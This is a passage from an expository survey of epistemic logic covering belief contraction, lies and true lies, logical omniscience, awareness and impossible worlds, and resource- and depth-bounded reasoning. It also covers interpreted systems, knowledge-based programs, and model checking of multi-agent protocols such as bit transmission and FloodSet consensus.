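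Belardinelli and Zhang instead return to ordinary accessibility links. When someone publicly says that φ might be false, each agent who believes φ at a world gets a link from that world to every world in the model where φ is false. The other links stay as they are. Alice's links, which led only to the world where the door is locked, now lead to both worlds.

Without a ranking, this operator cannot separate likely alternatives from far-fetched ones. If the model includes a world where burglars have forced the door, Alice now considers that possible too. The operator can also produce a model that violates KD45. Suppose Anne has looked at the coin and seen heads, and someone says that it might not be heads. She gets a link from the heads world to the tails world, but no new link at the tails world, because there she already believes tails. At the heads world, she now believes neither heads nor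 tails, but considers it possible that she believes tails, which violates axiom 5. Belardinelli and Zhang put no conditions on the links, partly because they want to model people who are wrong about their own beliefs.

Some of the AGM postulates for contraction also fail, mostly because of beliefs about beliefs:

- *Inclusion* forbids new beliefs. But after Bob's remark, Alice believes that she doesn't believe the door is locked, which is new.
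- *Success* requires her to give up the belief in question, if it is false at some world in the model. Suppose Bob tells Alice that she might falsely believe the door is locked. She stops believing that it is locked, and so remains sure that she has no such false belief.
- *Vacuity* requires that nothing changes if she did not believe φ in the first place. But another listener may have believed it, and the remark changes that listener's beliefs.

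Inclusion holds for beliefs about facts, and Success holds when φ is factual. Vacuity holds if no agent believes φ at any world of the model. The operator never removes links, so it never makes consistent beliefs inconsistent.

Belardinelli and Zhang model private remarks by giving event models a second set of links, which add possibilities regardless of what the agent believed before. In their example, Bob speaks to Alice while a third person, Clark, is distracted. Alice suspends judgement about whether the door is locked, but Clark still believes that it is locked and that Alice believes it is.

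### Lies, mistakes and bluffs

A speaker can also cause a false belief on purpose. According to the traditional definition, which Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2018), in *True Lies*, trace to Augustine, a lies to b if a believes ¬φ but says φ in order to make b believe φ. Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends on the speaker's beliefs and not on the facts. When a tells b that φ:

| | What a believes | What a wants |
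|---|---|---|
| Lie | B_a ¬φ | B_b φ |
| Bluff | ¬B_a φ ∧ ¬B_a ¬φ | B_b φ |
| Honest mistake | B_a φ, although φ is false | B_b φ |

A lie can happen to be true. If Anne believes that the marble is in the box and tells Sally that it is in the basket, she is lying even if someone has since moved it back to the basket. The basic language can express what a speaker believes and the result she wants, but it can't express that she wants it, because it has no operator for wanting.

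Suppose Anne has openly looked at the coin and seen heads, and Bob hasn't looked. She tells him that it is tails, and he trusts her. The event model has two events, *lie* with precondition B_a h and *honest* with precondition B_a ¬h. Anne can tell them apart, but Bob considers only *honest* possible in either case. The update gives the earlier two-world model, in which Bob wrongly believes that the coin is tails up and Anne knows he is mistaken.

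If Anne had been bluffing or mistaken, we would change only the actual event, because Bob takes it to be *honest* in every case. If he had already seen heads, though, the lie would leave him with no accessible world, as the truth did to Sally.

### Lies that come true

A false statement can become true because someone makes it. Ågotnes and colleagues study such *true lies* without modelling the speaker. In their approach, φ can be announced even if it is false, and the announcement keeps every world and removes only the listeners' links to worlds where φ is false. They call φ a true lie if, whenever φ is false, announcing it makes it true.

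Suppose the coin lies tails up and Bob has no opinion about it. Someone tells him, "Either the coin lies heads up, or you believe that it does":

h ∨ B_b h

Both halves of the sentence are false. Bob believes the speaker and knows that he doesn't believe h, so he concludes that the coin lies heads up. He now believes h, which makes the sentence true, although the coin still lies tails up.

The simpler lie "you believe that the coin lies heads up" also becomes true, but only by making Bob's beliefs inconsistent. He knows that the statement is false, so the announcement removes all his links.

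True lies, which are formulas that can be false but always become true when someone announces them, depend on introspection. If we put no conditions on the links, there are no true lies. At a world with no links, an announcement changes nothing, so a formula that always becomes true when announced must already be true there. It must then also be true at any world whose links lead only to such worlds, since the announcement removes none of those links. Repeating this argument shows that the formula is true at every world from which all chains of links end. Because every formula has limited depth, one that is false at some world is also false at a world from which all chains end. The formula therefore can't be false anywhere, so it is not a true lie.

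Lies can also come true by changing what people do. In a story that Ågotnes and colleagues adapt from a Chinese folktale, Yingtai and Shanbo would each go to a party if they believed the other was going, but neither plans to. Their friend Mei privately tells each of them that the other will be there, so both change their minds and go. The model represents this as two private lies followed by two private changes of plan, using postconditions for the changes of plan. Both are now right that the other is going, but each still believes that the other doesn't know whether to expect them.

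## Agents that do not reason perfectly

In the models so far, agents hold false beliefs because they missed an event or because someone misled them. They never reason incorrectly, because the truth clauses for knowledge and belief rule it out.

### Logical omniscience

Under the truth clause, an agent knows whatever is true at every world accessible to it. Agents therefore know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. This property is called *logical omniscience*. It also holds for belief, and dropping axiom 4 or 5 does not remove it.

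Logical omniscience can have absurd consequences. A beginner who has just learned the rules of chess would already know the best opening move, because the rules limit how long a game can last and so determine what each side can achieve after any opening move. Halpern and Pucella give a practical example in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*. Security analysts want to reason about attackers who cannot factor a large number, but a logically omniscient attacker knows the factors of every number.

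Hintikka saw the problem in 1962. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first responded by reinterpreting the logic. On this reading, K_a φ means only that φ is implicit in what a knows. If someone knows the axioms of a theory but denies a distant consequence of them, the denial is what Hintikka called "indefensible", a term that does not accuse the person of being irrational or dishonest. Critics objected that the term places the fault in the statement, when the cause is the person's limited capacity to reason.

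An agent who draws no conclusions at all would be just as unrealistic. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) therefore describes the task as balancing idealisation against the agents' logical abilities.

### Awareness

In the 1980s, Fagin and Halpern distinguished between what follows from an agent's information and what the agent is aware of. For each agent and each world, the modeller lists the formulas that the agent is aware of there. An agent *implicitly* believes φ if φ is true at every world accessible to her. She *explicitly* believes φ if she implicitly believes it and φ is on her list.

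Zoe, who can hear the yard but not see it, could not wonder about a fox because the model had no atom for one. We can now add an atom f for "there is a fox in the yard" and leave every formula containing f off her list. Like everyone, she implicitly believes f ∨ ¬f, but she does not explicitly believe it.

Unlike Zoe, who lacks a concept, the beginner at chess has all the concepts she needs. To represent the beginner, we have to put the rules on her list and leave off the statement of the best opening, although both are about the same pieces and squares. The definition allows this because the list can contain any formulas we like. But then the list only records which conclusions she has missed, not why she missed them.

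A natural restriction is that anyone who is aware of a formula is also aware of its parts, but this brings back some of the omniscience. If Anne explicitly believes p and p → q, she is aware of q, because it is part of p → q. She also implicitly believes q, so she explicitly believes it. Smets and Solaki argue in *The effort of reasoning* that an arbitrary list has no connection with an agent's competence in logic, and that restrictions on the list can let parts of the problem return.

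Awareness models also make agents too consistent. If the beginner considers at least one world possible, all her explicit beliefs are true at that world. She can fail to work out whether an opening is good, but she can't misjudge it, because the correct verdict is true at every world where the rules hold.

### Impossible worlds

In the 1970s, Hintikka took up a different repair, which adds *impossible worlds* to the model. An impossible world is a list of formulas that count as true there, and the list need not obey the laws of logic. Agent a believes φ if φ is true at every world she considers possible, including any impossible ones. Validity still depends only on the possible worlds, so the laws of logic remain valid.

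In chess, either White can force a win, or Black can, or each can force at least a draw, and the rules determine which. We can model a beginner who knows the rules but has no opinion about the answer by giving her three accessible worlds, one for each answer. The rules hold in all three. Two of the worlds are impossible because their answers contradict the rules, but she can't tell which two. If only one of the impossible worlds is accessible, she believes a wrong answer, which an awareness model could not represent. Halpern and Pucella show that her beliefs must be jointly consistent if at least one accessible world is possible, so she can believe both the rules and a wrong answer only if every accessible world is impossible.

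Impossible worlds also let agents be uncertain about logic and mathematics. The beginner might give probability 0.7 to the world where each side can force a draw, and divide the rest between the other two. In an awareness model where she is certain of the rules, the probability of a draw is always 0 or 1, because the answer is the same in every world. As Halpern and Pucella observe, awareness limits what agents know, but their probabilities still obey logic perfectly.

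The drawback of impossible worlds is that their definition alone doesn't rule out any set of beliefs. For any set of formulas, we can build an agent who believes exactly those by giving her one accessible world that lists them. Awareness models can do the same if we allow an agent with no accessible worlds. She implicitly believes everything, so her awareness list alone determines her explicit beliefs. The choice between the two approaches therefore often depends on what the modeller can justify. The modeller has to explain where the lists come from in an awareness model, or which impossibilities the agent takes seriously in a model with impossible worlds.

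### Putting a price on inference

If we know how an agent computes, we can define its knowledge by its algorithm. In *algorithmic knowledge*, an agent *a* knows φ if its algorithm outputs "yes" when given φ. Halpern and Pucella apply this to a standard model of a network attacker, which Dolev and Yao introduced in 1983. The attacker can split messages into parts but can decrypt them only with keys it already has, so it can hold an encrypted message without knowing what the message contains. The definition assumes that we can write down the algorithm, which is reasonable for an attacker we have specified ourselves but not for a chess player.

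Smets and Solaki instead model the individual steps of reasoning. Their language has an operator ⟨ρ⟩ for each inference rule ρ, and ⟨ρ⟩φ means that the agent can apply ρ and that φ is true afterwards. To apply a rule, the agent must have it available and have enough time, memory and other resources. When she applies it, each impossible world that contains its premises gains the conclusion. If the conclusion explicitly contradicts something the world already contains, the update removes that world.

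Their example is the muddy children puzzle with two muddy children, here Anne and Bob. Bob has said that he doesn't know whether he is muddy. Anne believes this, and she also believes that if she were clean, he would not have said it. She needs two steps to conclude that she is muddy:

1. She turns the conditional round to get "if Bob said that he doesn't know, I am muddy". This costs 5 units of time and 2 of memory.
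2. She combines this with what Bob said. This costs 2 units of time and 2 of memory.

Anne starts with 5 units of time and 7 of memory. After the first step she has no time left, so she never reaches the conclusion, although she believes everything she needs to derive it.

The numbers are only illustrative. Smets and Solaki cite experiments in which people find some rules harder to apply than others, but they acknowledge that these results support only a rough ordering of the rules by difficulty, not exact values. Their agent is still idealised in that she uses only valid rules, applies them without slips, and never tolerates an open contradiction. She also uses up memory as she uses up time, and can't free any memory by forgetting. The logic covers one agent, and Smets and Solaki leave an extension to several for later work.

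Limited resources can restrict more than an agent's inferences. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) models the resources agents need to obtain information. Agents can also be limited in how many levels of belief they can handle.

### Limits on nesting

*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* assigns each agent a depth, which is a whole number, at each world. Agent a knows φ if φ is true at every accessible world and a's depth is at least the modal depth of φ. With depth 0, Anne can know that the coin lies heads up, but not that Bob knows it or that she knows it herself. So K_a h and K_a K_a h, which are equivalent in S5, are not equivalent here. The language also has atoms for the agents' depths, so agents can reason about one another's limits.

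A depth limit does not solve the chess problem. The rules and the best opening have depth 0, so an agent of depth 0 who knows the rules still knows the best opening. Agents remain logically omniscient about every formula within their depth. An agent who cannot make a single inference may still hold deeply nested beliefs if someone has stated them to her directly. Limits on depth and limits on inference are therefore independent, and a realistic model of a person would probably need both.

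After following an announcement of depth 1, an agent can reason to one level less than before. This is because, by the reduction axiom, knowing ψ after someone announces φ requires knowing [φ!]ψ beforehand, and the depth of that formula is the depth of φ plus the depth of ψ.

Suppose all three muddy children are muddy, and they speak in turn after their father's statement. Carol says she doesn't know whether she is muddy, and then Bob says the same about himself. A perfect reasoner in Anne's place would now know that she is muddy, because if she were clean, Bob would have worked out from Carol's remark that he was muddy.

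Each remark has depth 1. If Anne has depth 1, she can follow Carol's remark but has no depth left to follow Bob's, so she never finds out whether she is muddy. In general, when k children are muddy, a muddy child can find out that she is muddy only if she has depth at least k − 1 and knows that she does.

Depth 2 may not be enough for Anne, because her reasoning relies on Bob having followed Carol. Anne may consider it possible that Bob has depth 0, in which case Carol's remark would have been too deep for him to work out from it that he is muddy. If so, she learns nothing about her own forehead from his not knowing. She is certain to find out whether she is muddy if she knows that she has depth at least 2 and that Bob has depth at least 1. With more children, she must also know that the next child knows that a further child is deep enough, and so on.

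The logic also needs a rule for agents who can't follow an announcement. If they lost depth anyway, an agent could end up knowing nothing, not even p ∨ ¬p, which the paper calls *amnesia*. Another definition lets a shallow agent acquire conclusions that others drew from an announcement she could not follow, which the paper calls *knowledge leakage*. The paper's preferred update avoids both problems by keeping a copy of every world as it was before the announcement. Agents who are too shallow can't tell the copies from the updated worlds, so they keep what they knew about the facts but become unsure what the others have learned.

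These copies make models grow with each announcement instead of shrinking. Limiting the agents' reasoning makes formulas harder to check, since checking is NP-hard here but takes polynomial time in ordinary public announcement logic.

### Being wrong about how someone reasons

In the standard models, agents are perfect reasoners and also regard one another as perfect reasoners. If ψ follows from φ, then B_b φ → B_b ψ is valid. It is therefore true at every world Anne considers possible, which gives:

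B_a(B_b φ → B_b ψ)

In standard epistemic logic, if Anne believes that Bob knows the rules of chess, she must also believe that he knows the best opening, because it follows from the rules. All agents share one model, and whatever holds throughout that model is common knowledge, including the fact that every agent knows all the logical consequences of what they know. Anne can therefore be wrong about what information Bob has, but not about how he draws conclusions from it.

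In the depth-bounded logic, Anne can be unsure of Bob's depth, but the S5 conditions prevent her from being wrong about it. Awareness lists can remove this restriction because they can differ from world to world. Suppose the statement of the best opening is missing from Bob's list at the actual world but is on his list at every world Anne considers possible. She then credits him with an explicit belief that he lacks.

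A practical program needs some policy for ascribing beliefs when it has little evidence. *An ascription-based approach to speech acts* describes a program, ViewGen, that ascribes its own beliefs to others unless it has evidence against doing so. For example, ViewGen believes that the world is round, so it ascribes that belief to a stranger but not to someone it takes to be a flat-earther. This policy weakens the principle B_a φ → B_a B_b φ, which allows no exceptions and so made it impossible to ascribe an error. ViewGen can ascribe errors, but it will still ascribe beliefs to people who lack them whenever it has no evidence of the difference. It doesn't extend the policy to goals and intentions, which people are less likely to share.

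*Reasoning about Incomplete Agents* (Chalupsky and Shapiro, 1996) presents a logic that a computer agent, Cassie, uses to reason about other people's beliefs. People don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so Cassie's conclusions about them may be wrong. The logic therefore lets her withdraw a conclusion when she finds out more.

Ascribing beliefs to an agent with limited reasoning is harder when the agent ascribing them is also limited. Alechina, Logan and colleagues model such agents in *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources* and find that they can ascribe beliefs incorrectly. Suppose Bob has time for only one more inference, and Anne tries to predict his conclusion by making one inference herself. Even if they start from the same premises and use the same rules, she will be wrong if he chooses a different inference. To predict his conclusion reliably,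 she also needs to know which inferences he tries first.

An agent can ascribe beliefs to someone who doesn't exist. *Changing Agents and Ascribing Beliefs in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) extends event models so that an event can add or remove agents. When a new warden joins a dormitory, the warden receives the links of everyone who sees the arrival, so the warden believes only what all of them believe. If the guard believes p and the residents don't, the warden has no belief about p.

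They also model a children's story in which a mouse scares off a fox by inventing a monster, the gruffalo, that likes to eat foxes. The gruffalo exists and has beliefs of its own in the worlds the fox considers possible, but it doesn't exist in those the mouse considers possible. An agent exists at a world if it has at least one link from there, so these models have to give up seriality. An absent agent then vacuously believes everything, so to find out whether the fox believes the gruffalo exists, we have to check whether the gruffalo has links from the worlds the fox considers possible, not just what it believes there.

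### Does the logic have to describe how people think?

Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Towards a logical formalisation of Theory of Mind* (2019), doubt that standard epistemic logic is suitable for modelling how people attribute beliefs. They object to logical omniscience and full introspection, but their main criticism is that the truth clause for belief is simple only because the model already contains every alternative that any agent considers possible, including alternatives about other agents. People may be unable to keep such a structure in mind.

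Their replacement has a simple model and a more complicated truth clause. The model is a sequence of states, each of which records only where the objects are and who can see what. For the Sally–Anne story there are four:

| State | Marble | Sally sees | Anne sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sally's hand | Anne, marble | Sally, marble |
| 2 | basket | Anne, marble | Sally, marble |
| 3, after Sally leaves | basket | neither | marble |
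| 4 | box | neither | marble |

Sally believes the marble is where it was in the most recent state in which she sees it. This is state 2, so she believes it is in the basket. Anne's belief about Sally's belief comes from the most recent state in which Anne sees Sally and Sally sees the marble. This is also state 2, so Anne believes that Sally believes it is in the basket. Longer chains of belief work the same way, with one more line of sight to check for each extra agent. If no state meets the condition, the agent has no such belief.

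Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada argue that this search reflects the effort of recalling earlier events and taking another person's perspective, and so could explain why people find higher-order questions harder. The Sally–Anne story supports only the part about perspective, because both questions lead back to the same state and the second is harder only because it requires an extra line of sight.

The method is also much less expressive than epistemic logic. It can express chains of beliefs about where an object is, but not "Bob believes that Anne knows whether the coin lies heads up". All beliefs come from seeing, so agents cannot form beliefs from announcements or lies. The paper suggests adding communication by keeping separate states for each agent. It also suggests a function that specifies whose perspective one agent ascribes to another. Such a function could represent a child who assumes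 that everyone shares her beliefs.

Defenders of the standard logic can reply that it is meant to specify what rational agents should conclude, not to describe a psychological process, and that experiments study what fallible people do. Solaki and Velázquez-Quesada report this defence and answer that a logic is more useful if it prescribes behaviour that people can achieve. Smets and Solaki also regard their logic as a standard for reasoners, but one that takes limits of time and memory into account.

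The reply works for the person who attributes the belief. A child passes the Sally–Anne task by giving the right answer, however she arrives at it, and both approaches give the same answer. But the reply doesn't help when the person whose beliefs are being described reasons imperfectly. If Bob has just learned the rules of chess and we ask what he believes the best opening is, the correct answer may be that he has no idea. The standard logic implies that he knows the best opening, so it fails here even as a specification of correct answers.

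## Specifying and checking systems of artificial agents

Logical omniscience matters less when the agents are programs and their designer wants to know what the programs' data guarantee. In such cases, computer scientists use a version of epistemic logic to state requirements for systems of agents and to check automatically whether the programs meet them.

### Interpreted systems

An *interpreted system* is a model of a running multi-agent program. Halpern and Moses, in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (2003), build it from four notions:

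- An agent's *local state* is all the information available to it at one moment, such as the values of its variables.
- A *global state* consists of every agent's local state and the state of the environment, which covers whatever else matters, such as messages in transit.
- A *run* is one complete way the program could execute. It has a global state for each time 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- A *point* (r, m) is time m in run r.

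The interpreted system is the set of all possible runs, together with a list of the atoms true at each global state. If r_a(m) is agent a's local state at the point (r, m), the truth clause for knowledge is:

- K_a φ is true at (r, m) exactly if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) where r′_a(m′) = r_a(m).

Points serve as possible worlds, and agent a's links join the points at which a has the same local state. This relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so knowledge obeys S5. The runs and local states determine the links, so the modeller doesn't have to specify them separately.

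The designer ascribes knowledge to a program from outside, and the program need not reason about it. Suppose a receiver has a variable that equals 1 only in runs where the sender's bit is 1. When the variable equals 1, the receiver knows that the bit is 1, even if no line of its code uses that fact.

Since the links are reflexive, this knowledge can't be false. If the channel could flip bits, there would be a run in which the variable equals 1 and the bit is 0, so the receiver would not know the bit. A designer who forgets such runs will credit the receiver with knowledge that the real device lacks.

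To specify belief, the designer has to say which runs an agent disregards. Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden (2025), in *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols*, do this for systems where some agents may be faulty. They define B_a φ as K_a(a is not faulty → φ), so an agent believes whatever follows from its information and the assumption that it is not faulty. A faulty agent can then have false beliefs. But an agent that knows it is faulty believes everything, so this definition does not guarantee seriality.

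Halpern and Moses rank the runs instead. Runs in which everyone follows the protocol have rank 0, and all others have a higher rank. An agent believes φ if φ is true at the lowest-ranked points that match its local state. As in a plausibility model, the agent's beliefs can be false, but here only if someone has departed from the protocol.

### Requirements about knowledge and time

Most requirements concern how knowledge changes over a run, so the language also needs temporal operators. The formula ○φ means that φ is true at the next moment, ◇φ that φ is true now or at some later time, and □φ that φ is true now and at all later times. A system meets a requirement if the formula expressing it is true at the start of every run.

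**Eventual knowledge.** If p stands for "the bit is 1", the formula ◇(K_R p ∨ K_R ¬p) means that the receiver R eventually knows the bit. If the channel can lose every message, the formula is false in some runs. The designer then has to exclude those runs by assuming that a message gets through if the sender repeats it often enough.

**Secrecy.** To keep p secret from agent a, we require □(¬K_a p ∧ ¬K_a ¬p). *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2007) discusses a subtler case, David Chaum's *dining cryptographers*. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the NSA paid, without revealing which cryptographer paid if it did not.

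Each pair of neighbours flips a coin that only those two can see. Each person then announces whether the two coins they see match, but a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. If nobody at the table paid, the number of "different" announcements is even, because each coin affects two announcements. A payer makes the number odd. If the number is odd and Anne did not pay, this should be true after the announcements:

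K_a(paid_b ∨ paid_c) ∧ ¬K_a paid_b ∧ ¬K_a paid_c

Anne cannot see the coin that Bob and Carol share. If it landed one way, the announcements mean that Bob paid, and if it landed the other way, that Carol did. So Anne considers it possible that either of them paid.

**Acting only when a condition is known.** A robot arm should move only when it knows that nobody is within reach, so we require □(move → K_a clear). If the robot's actions depend only on its local state, this is equivalent to the simpler requirement □(move → clear). A robot that moves at one point also moves at every other point where it has the same local state. If it moves only when the area is clear, the area is clear at all those points, which is the definition of K_a clear. The version with K_a is still useful because it shows the designer that the robot's sensors must determine whether the area is clear.

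Requirements can also include deadlines. *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) requires agents in a wireless network to regain accurate knowledge within a set time after a disturbance and then to keep it for a set time. The paper uses "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably, but in an interpreted system knowledge is always accurate, although an agent can lose it. To require recovery from misinformation, the designer therefore needs a belief operator and has to require both B_a φ and φ.

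### The bit transmission problem

A designer can also put tests for knowledge into the program itself. The result is a *knowledge-based program*, which tells each agent what to do depending on what it knows. The standard example has a sender S with a bit, 0 or 1, and a receiver R. The channel can lose any message in either direction but never alters one. Write K_R(bit) for K_R(bit = 0) ∨ K_R(bit = 1). In every round, the agents do the following:

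- Sender: if K_S K_R(bit), do nothing. Otherwise, send the bit.
- Receiver: if K_R(bit) and ¬K_R K_S K_R(bit), send an acknowledgement. Otherwise, do nothing.

A computer cannot run this program directly, because whether a test like K_S K_R(bit) is true depends on which other points the system can reach as well as on the agent's local state. We therefore have to replace each test with one about the agent's own variables.

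*Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) models a system that goes through up to three stages. The bit can take two values, so the system has six reachable global states.

| Stage | Sender's local state | Receiver's local state |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing delivered | the bit, no acknowledgement | nothing |
| Bit delivered | the bit, no acknowledgement | the bit |
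| Acknowledgement delivered | the bit, an acknowledgement | the bit |

We can now work out when each test is true:

1. R knows the bit exactly when it has received it. Before that, its local state is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1.
2. S knows that R knows the bit exactly when S has an acknowledgement. Without one, S cannot tell whether the bit has arrived. With one, S can be sure, because R sends acknowledgements only when it knows the bit.
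3. R never knows that S knows this. R's local state is the same at the last two stages, and at the earlier of them S has no acknowledgement.

Substituting these results gives an ordinary protocol. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver waits for the bit and then sends acknowledgements forever, because it can never be sure that one has arrived.

The derivation is circular, since we used the receiver's rule to work out which states are reachable and then used those states to interpret the rule. We therefore have to check the result by running the ordinary protocol, finding the states it reaches, and evaluating the original tests there. The protocol *implements* the knowledge-based program if the tests lead to the same actions that the protocol takes. This protocol reaches the same six states we used in the derivation, so it implements the program.

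The advantage of the knowledge-based program is that it doesn't depend on how the sender learns that the bit has arrived. Halpern and Moses consider a network in which every message takes exactly five rounds. A sender that waits for an acknowledgement sends the bit ten times, while one that has a clock and stops once it knows the bit has arrived sends it only five times.

### Programs with no implementation, and programs with several

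Even five times seems wasteful if delivery is certain. It is natural to let the sender stop as soon as it knows that the bit *will* arrive:

if K_S ◇(R has the bit), do nothing; otherwise, send the bit.

No protocol implements this program. If the sender ever sends the bit, it knows from the start that the bit will arrive, because it knows its own protocol. The test is then true, so the sender should not send the bit. But if the sender never sends the bit, the bit never arrives, the test is false, and the sender should send it. Halpern and Moses report that this program appeared in a draft of the 1995 textbook and that they didn't see the problem for several months.

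The sender should instead check whether the bit *would* arrive if it sent nothing now. → cannot express this because "I send nothing → the bit arrives" is automatically true whenever the sender is sending. Halpern and Moses use a counterfactual conditional, which is true if the bit arrives in the most similar runs where the sender sends nothing in that round. In those runs the sender departs from its protocol, so the system must include runs that the protocol rules out. The sender then no longer *knows* that everyone follows the protocol, but it believes so under the ranking of runs. With this test, it sends the bit once.

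Other programs have several implementations. In an example that Knapp and colleagues discuss, an agent cannot see a variable x, which starts at 0. The program has two rules:

- If K_a(x ≠ 1), the agent may set x to 3.
- If K_a(x ≠ 3), the agent may set x to 1.

Suppose x can become 3 but never 1. Then the agent knows that x ≠ 1 but not that x ≠ 3, so it can use only the first rule, as we supposed. The same reasoning works if x can become 1 but never 3. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing in the program favors either one.

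A program has exactly one implementation if every agent can always tell the time from its local state and no test refers to the future. What an agent knows at time m then depends only on which points are possible at time m, and these depend only on earlier actions. We can therefore work out the protocol one round at a time. The sender's faulty test violates the second condition, and the agent that cannot see x violates the first because it has no clock. The conditions are not necessary, since the six-state model of bit transmission has no clock either, but its program still has exactly one implementation.

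For programs without clocks, Knapp and colleagues calculate which states the program *must* be able to reach and which it *can* reach. If the two sets are the same, the program has a definite meaning. The sets differ for the two rules about x. The program must be able to reach x = 0, but it can also reach 1 and 3, so the method leaves the program's meaning undecided.

### Model checking

*Model checking* determines whether a formula is true in a given system. The input is a description of the agents and their environment, together with the requirement. The checker then works as follows:

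1. It finds the reachable global states, by starting with the initial ones and adding every state that a single step can lead to, until there are no more.
2. As in any finite model, it works through the parts of the formula from the smallest upwards and finds the set of states where each part is true.
3. For K_a φ, it takes the states where φ is false, adds every state that agent a cannot distinguish from one of them, and takes the complement of the result.
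4. For □φ, it takes the states where φ is false and keeps adding states from which a single step leads into the set. When there are no more to add, it takes the complement.
5. For C_G φ, it starts with all the reachable states where φ is true. It keeps removing states where some member of G considers possible a state outside the set, until the set stops shrinking.
6. It checks whether every initial state is in the set for the whole formula.

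To evaluate K_S K_R(bit) in the bit transmission model, the checker starts with the two states where K_R(bit) is false because nothing has arrived. It then adds the two states where only the bit has arrived, since S cannot distinguish them from the first two. The formula holds in the complement, which contains the two states where S has an acknowledgement, as we found by hand.

Each step is fast relative to the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the size of the program, because every additional two-valued variable can double it. This is called the *state explosion problem*. Lomuscio and Penczek report checks of the dining cryptographers with eight or more people, where the model has about 10³⁶ states, too many for any computer to list one at a time.

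### Symbolic methods

*Symbolic* model checkers avoid listing states one by one by representing a set of states as a formula that is true at exactly those states. They usually store the formula as a *binary decision diagram* (BDD), a graph that tests one variable after another. For a ∨ (b ∧ c), the diagram tests a first and stops if it is true. Otherwise it tests b, and then c only if b is true. The diagram contains three tests, while a truth table has eight rows. If the order of the variables is fixed, each set has exactly one fully reduced diagram, so the checker can easily tell whether two sets are the same.

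The program SMCDEL applies this method to dynamic epistemic logic. Its models consist of a set of atoms, a formula that every possible state must satisfy, and a list of the atoms each agent can observe (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues 2025, *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*). K_a φ means that φ is true for all permitted values of the atoms that agent a cannot observe.

In the coin example, the only atom is h, which Anne observes and Bob does not. K_a h therefore reduces to h, and K_b h reduces to "h is true whatever the value of h", which is false. To represent false beliefs, SMCDEL replaces the list of observed atoms with a formula about pairs of states. If Bob wrongly believes that the coin lies tails up, the formula links every state to the states where h is false.

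Checking a model can remain hard even when its description is compact. Behnke and colleagues compare input that lists every world with input that describes the model symbolically. If every world is listed, a checker can evaluate formulas of epistemic logic, with or without public announcements, in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows at most as a fixed power of the size of the input. If the input is symbolic, the same task is *PSPACE-complete*. It needs only polynomial memory but is as hard as any problem with that property, and all known methods can take exponential time. With event models, the task is PSPACE-complete for both kinds of input.

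Their proof turns knowledge operators into quantifiers. Suppose agent 1 observes every atom except p, and agent 2 observes every atom except q. K_1 means "for both values of p", and ¬K_2¬ means "for some value of q". A model checker can therefore evaluate any formula of the form "for every p there is a q such that …", a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Behnke and colleagues conclude that modellers should write the symbolic description directly instead of building a list of worlds and translating it, since the list may already be exponentially large.

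MCMAS and MCK are model checkers for interpreted systems, and both use BDDs. In MCMAS, the designer lists each agent's local states and actions, which actions it may take in each local state, and how its local state changes. MCK lets the designer choose how much agents remember. An agent's local state can contain its present observation alone, that observation and the time, or everything it has observed so far. This choice can change whether a requirement holds, because an agent with a full memory can know a secret that its present observation doesn't reveal.

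Systems whose variables can take any integer value have infinitely many states. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) handles some such systems by translating questions about a program into first-order logic, for which automatic solvers exist. The agents in these systems remember the old value of any variable they can see. *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled by Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adds operators for what a group of agents can bring about, so a designer can check whether the group has a strategy for reaching some state of knowledge.

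### What a model checker found in consensus protocols

Alpturer and colleagues used MCK to look for agents that wait longer than they need to. In their main problem, each of n agents starts with a preferred value, and up to t of them may crash. All the working agents must choose the same value in the same round, and some agent must have started with that value. Like the generals' attack, a simultaneous decision depends on common knowledge. Here the agents need common belief, as defined above for agents that may be faulty, that some agent started with the value.

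In the textbook protocol FloodSet, each agent repeatedly broadcasts all the values it has seen, then picks the lowest after t + 1 rounds, where t is the maximum number of crashes. Analysis with the model checker MCK showed that this is sometimes later than necessary. With three agents and up to two crashes, the working agents need only two rounds instead of three to reach the common belief required for a decision.

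The result holds because two working agents can have seen different values after m rounds only if some value passed along a chain of m agents, each of which crashed after sending it to just the next. This takes m + 2 agents, including the two working ones. With n agents, the working agents must therefore have seen the same values after n − 1 rounds, however many crashes the designer allows for.

MCK can also construct a protocol from a knowledge-based program. When Alpturer and colleagues let agents count the messages they received in each round, the tool found another shortcut. An agent that receives only its own message can decide at once, because all the others have crashed.

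The method works only for small groups. Checking FloodSet with at most one crash took 0.15 seconds for three agents, about 6 seconds for five and 73 seconds for six. With six agents and up to two crashes, the check exceeded the ten-minute limit. Constructing protocols was even slower, and in early tests many of the cases that timed out were still running after two days. Alpturer and colleagues therefore suggest constructing a protocol for a few agents, guessing the general rule, and using the model checker to test the guess on slightly larger groups. The general rule then needs a proof by hand, which they have since given for FloodSet and for the version with counting.

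### Are the requirements consistent?

Before there is a system to check, a designer may want to know whether any system could meet the requirements. A formula is *satisfiable* if it is true at some world of some model. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the complexity of deciding this for S5 and KD45:

| Language | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|
| One agent | NP-complete |
| Two or more agents | PSPACE-complete |
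| Two or more agents, with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |

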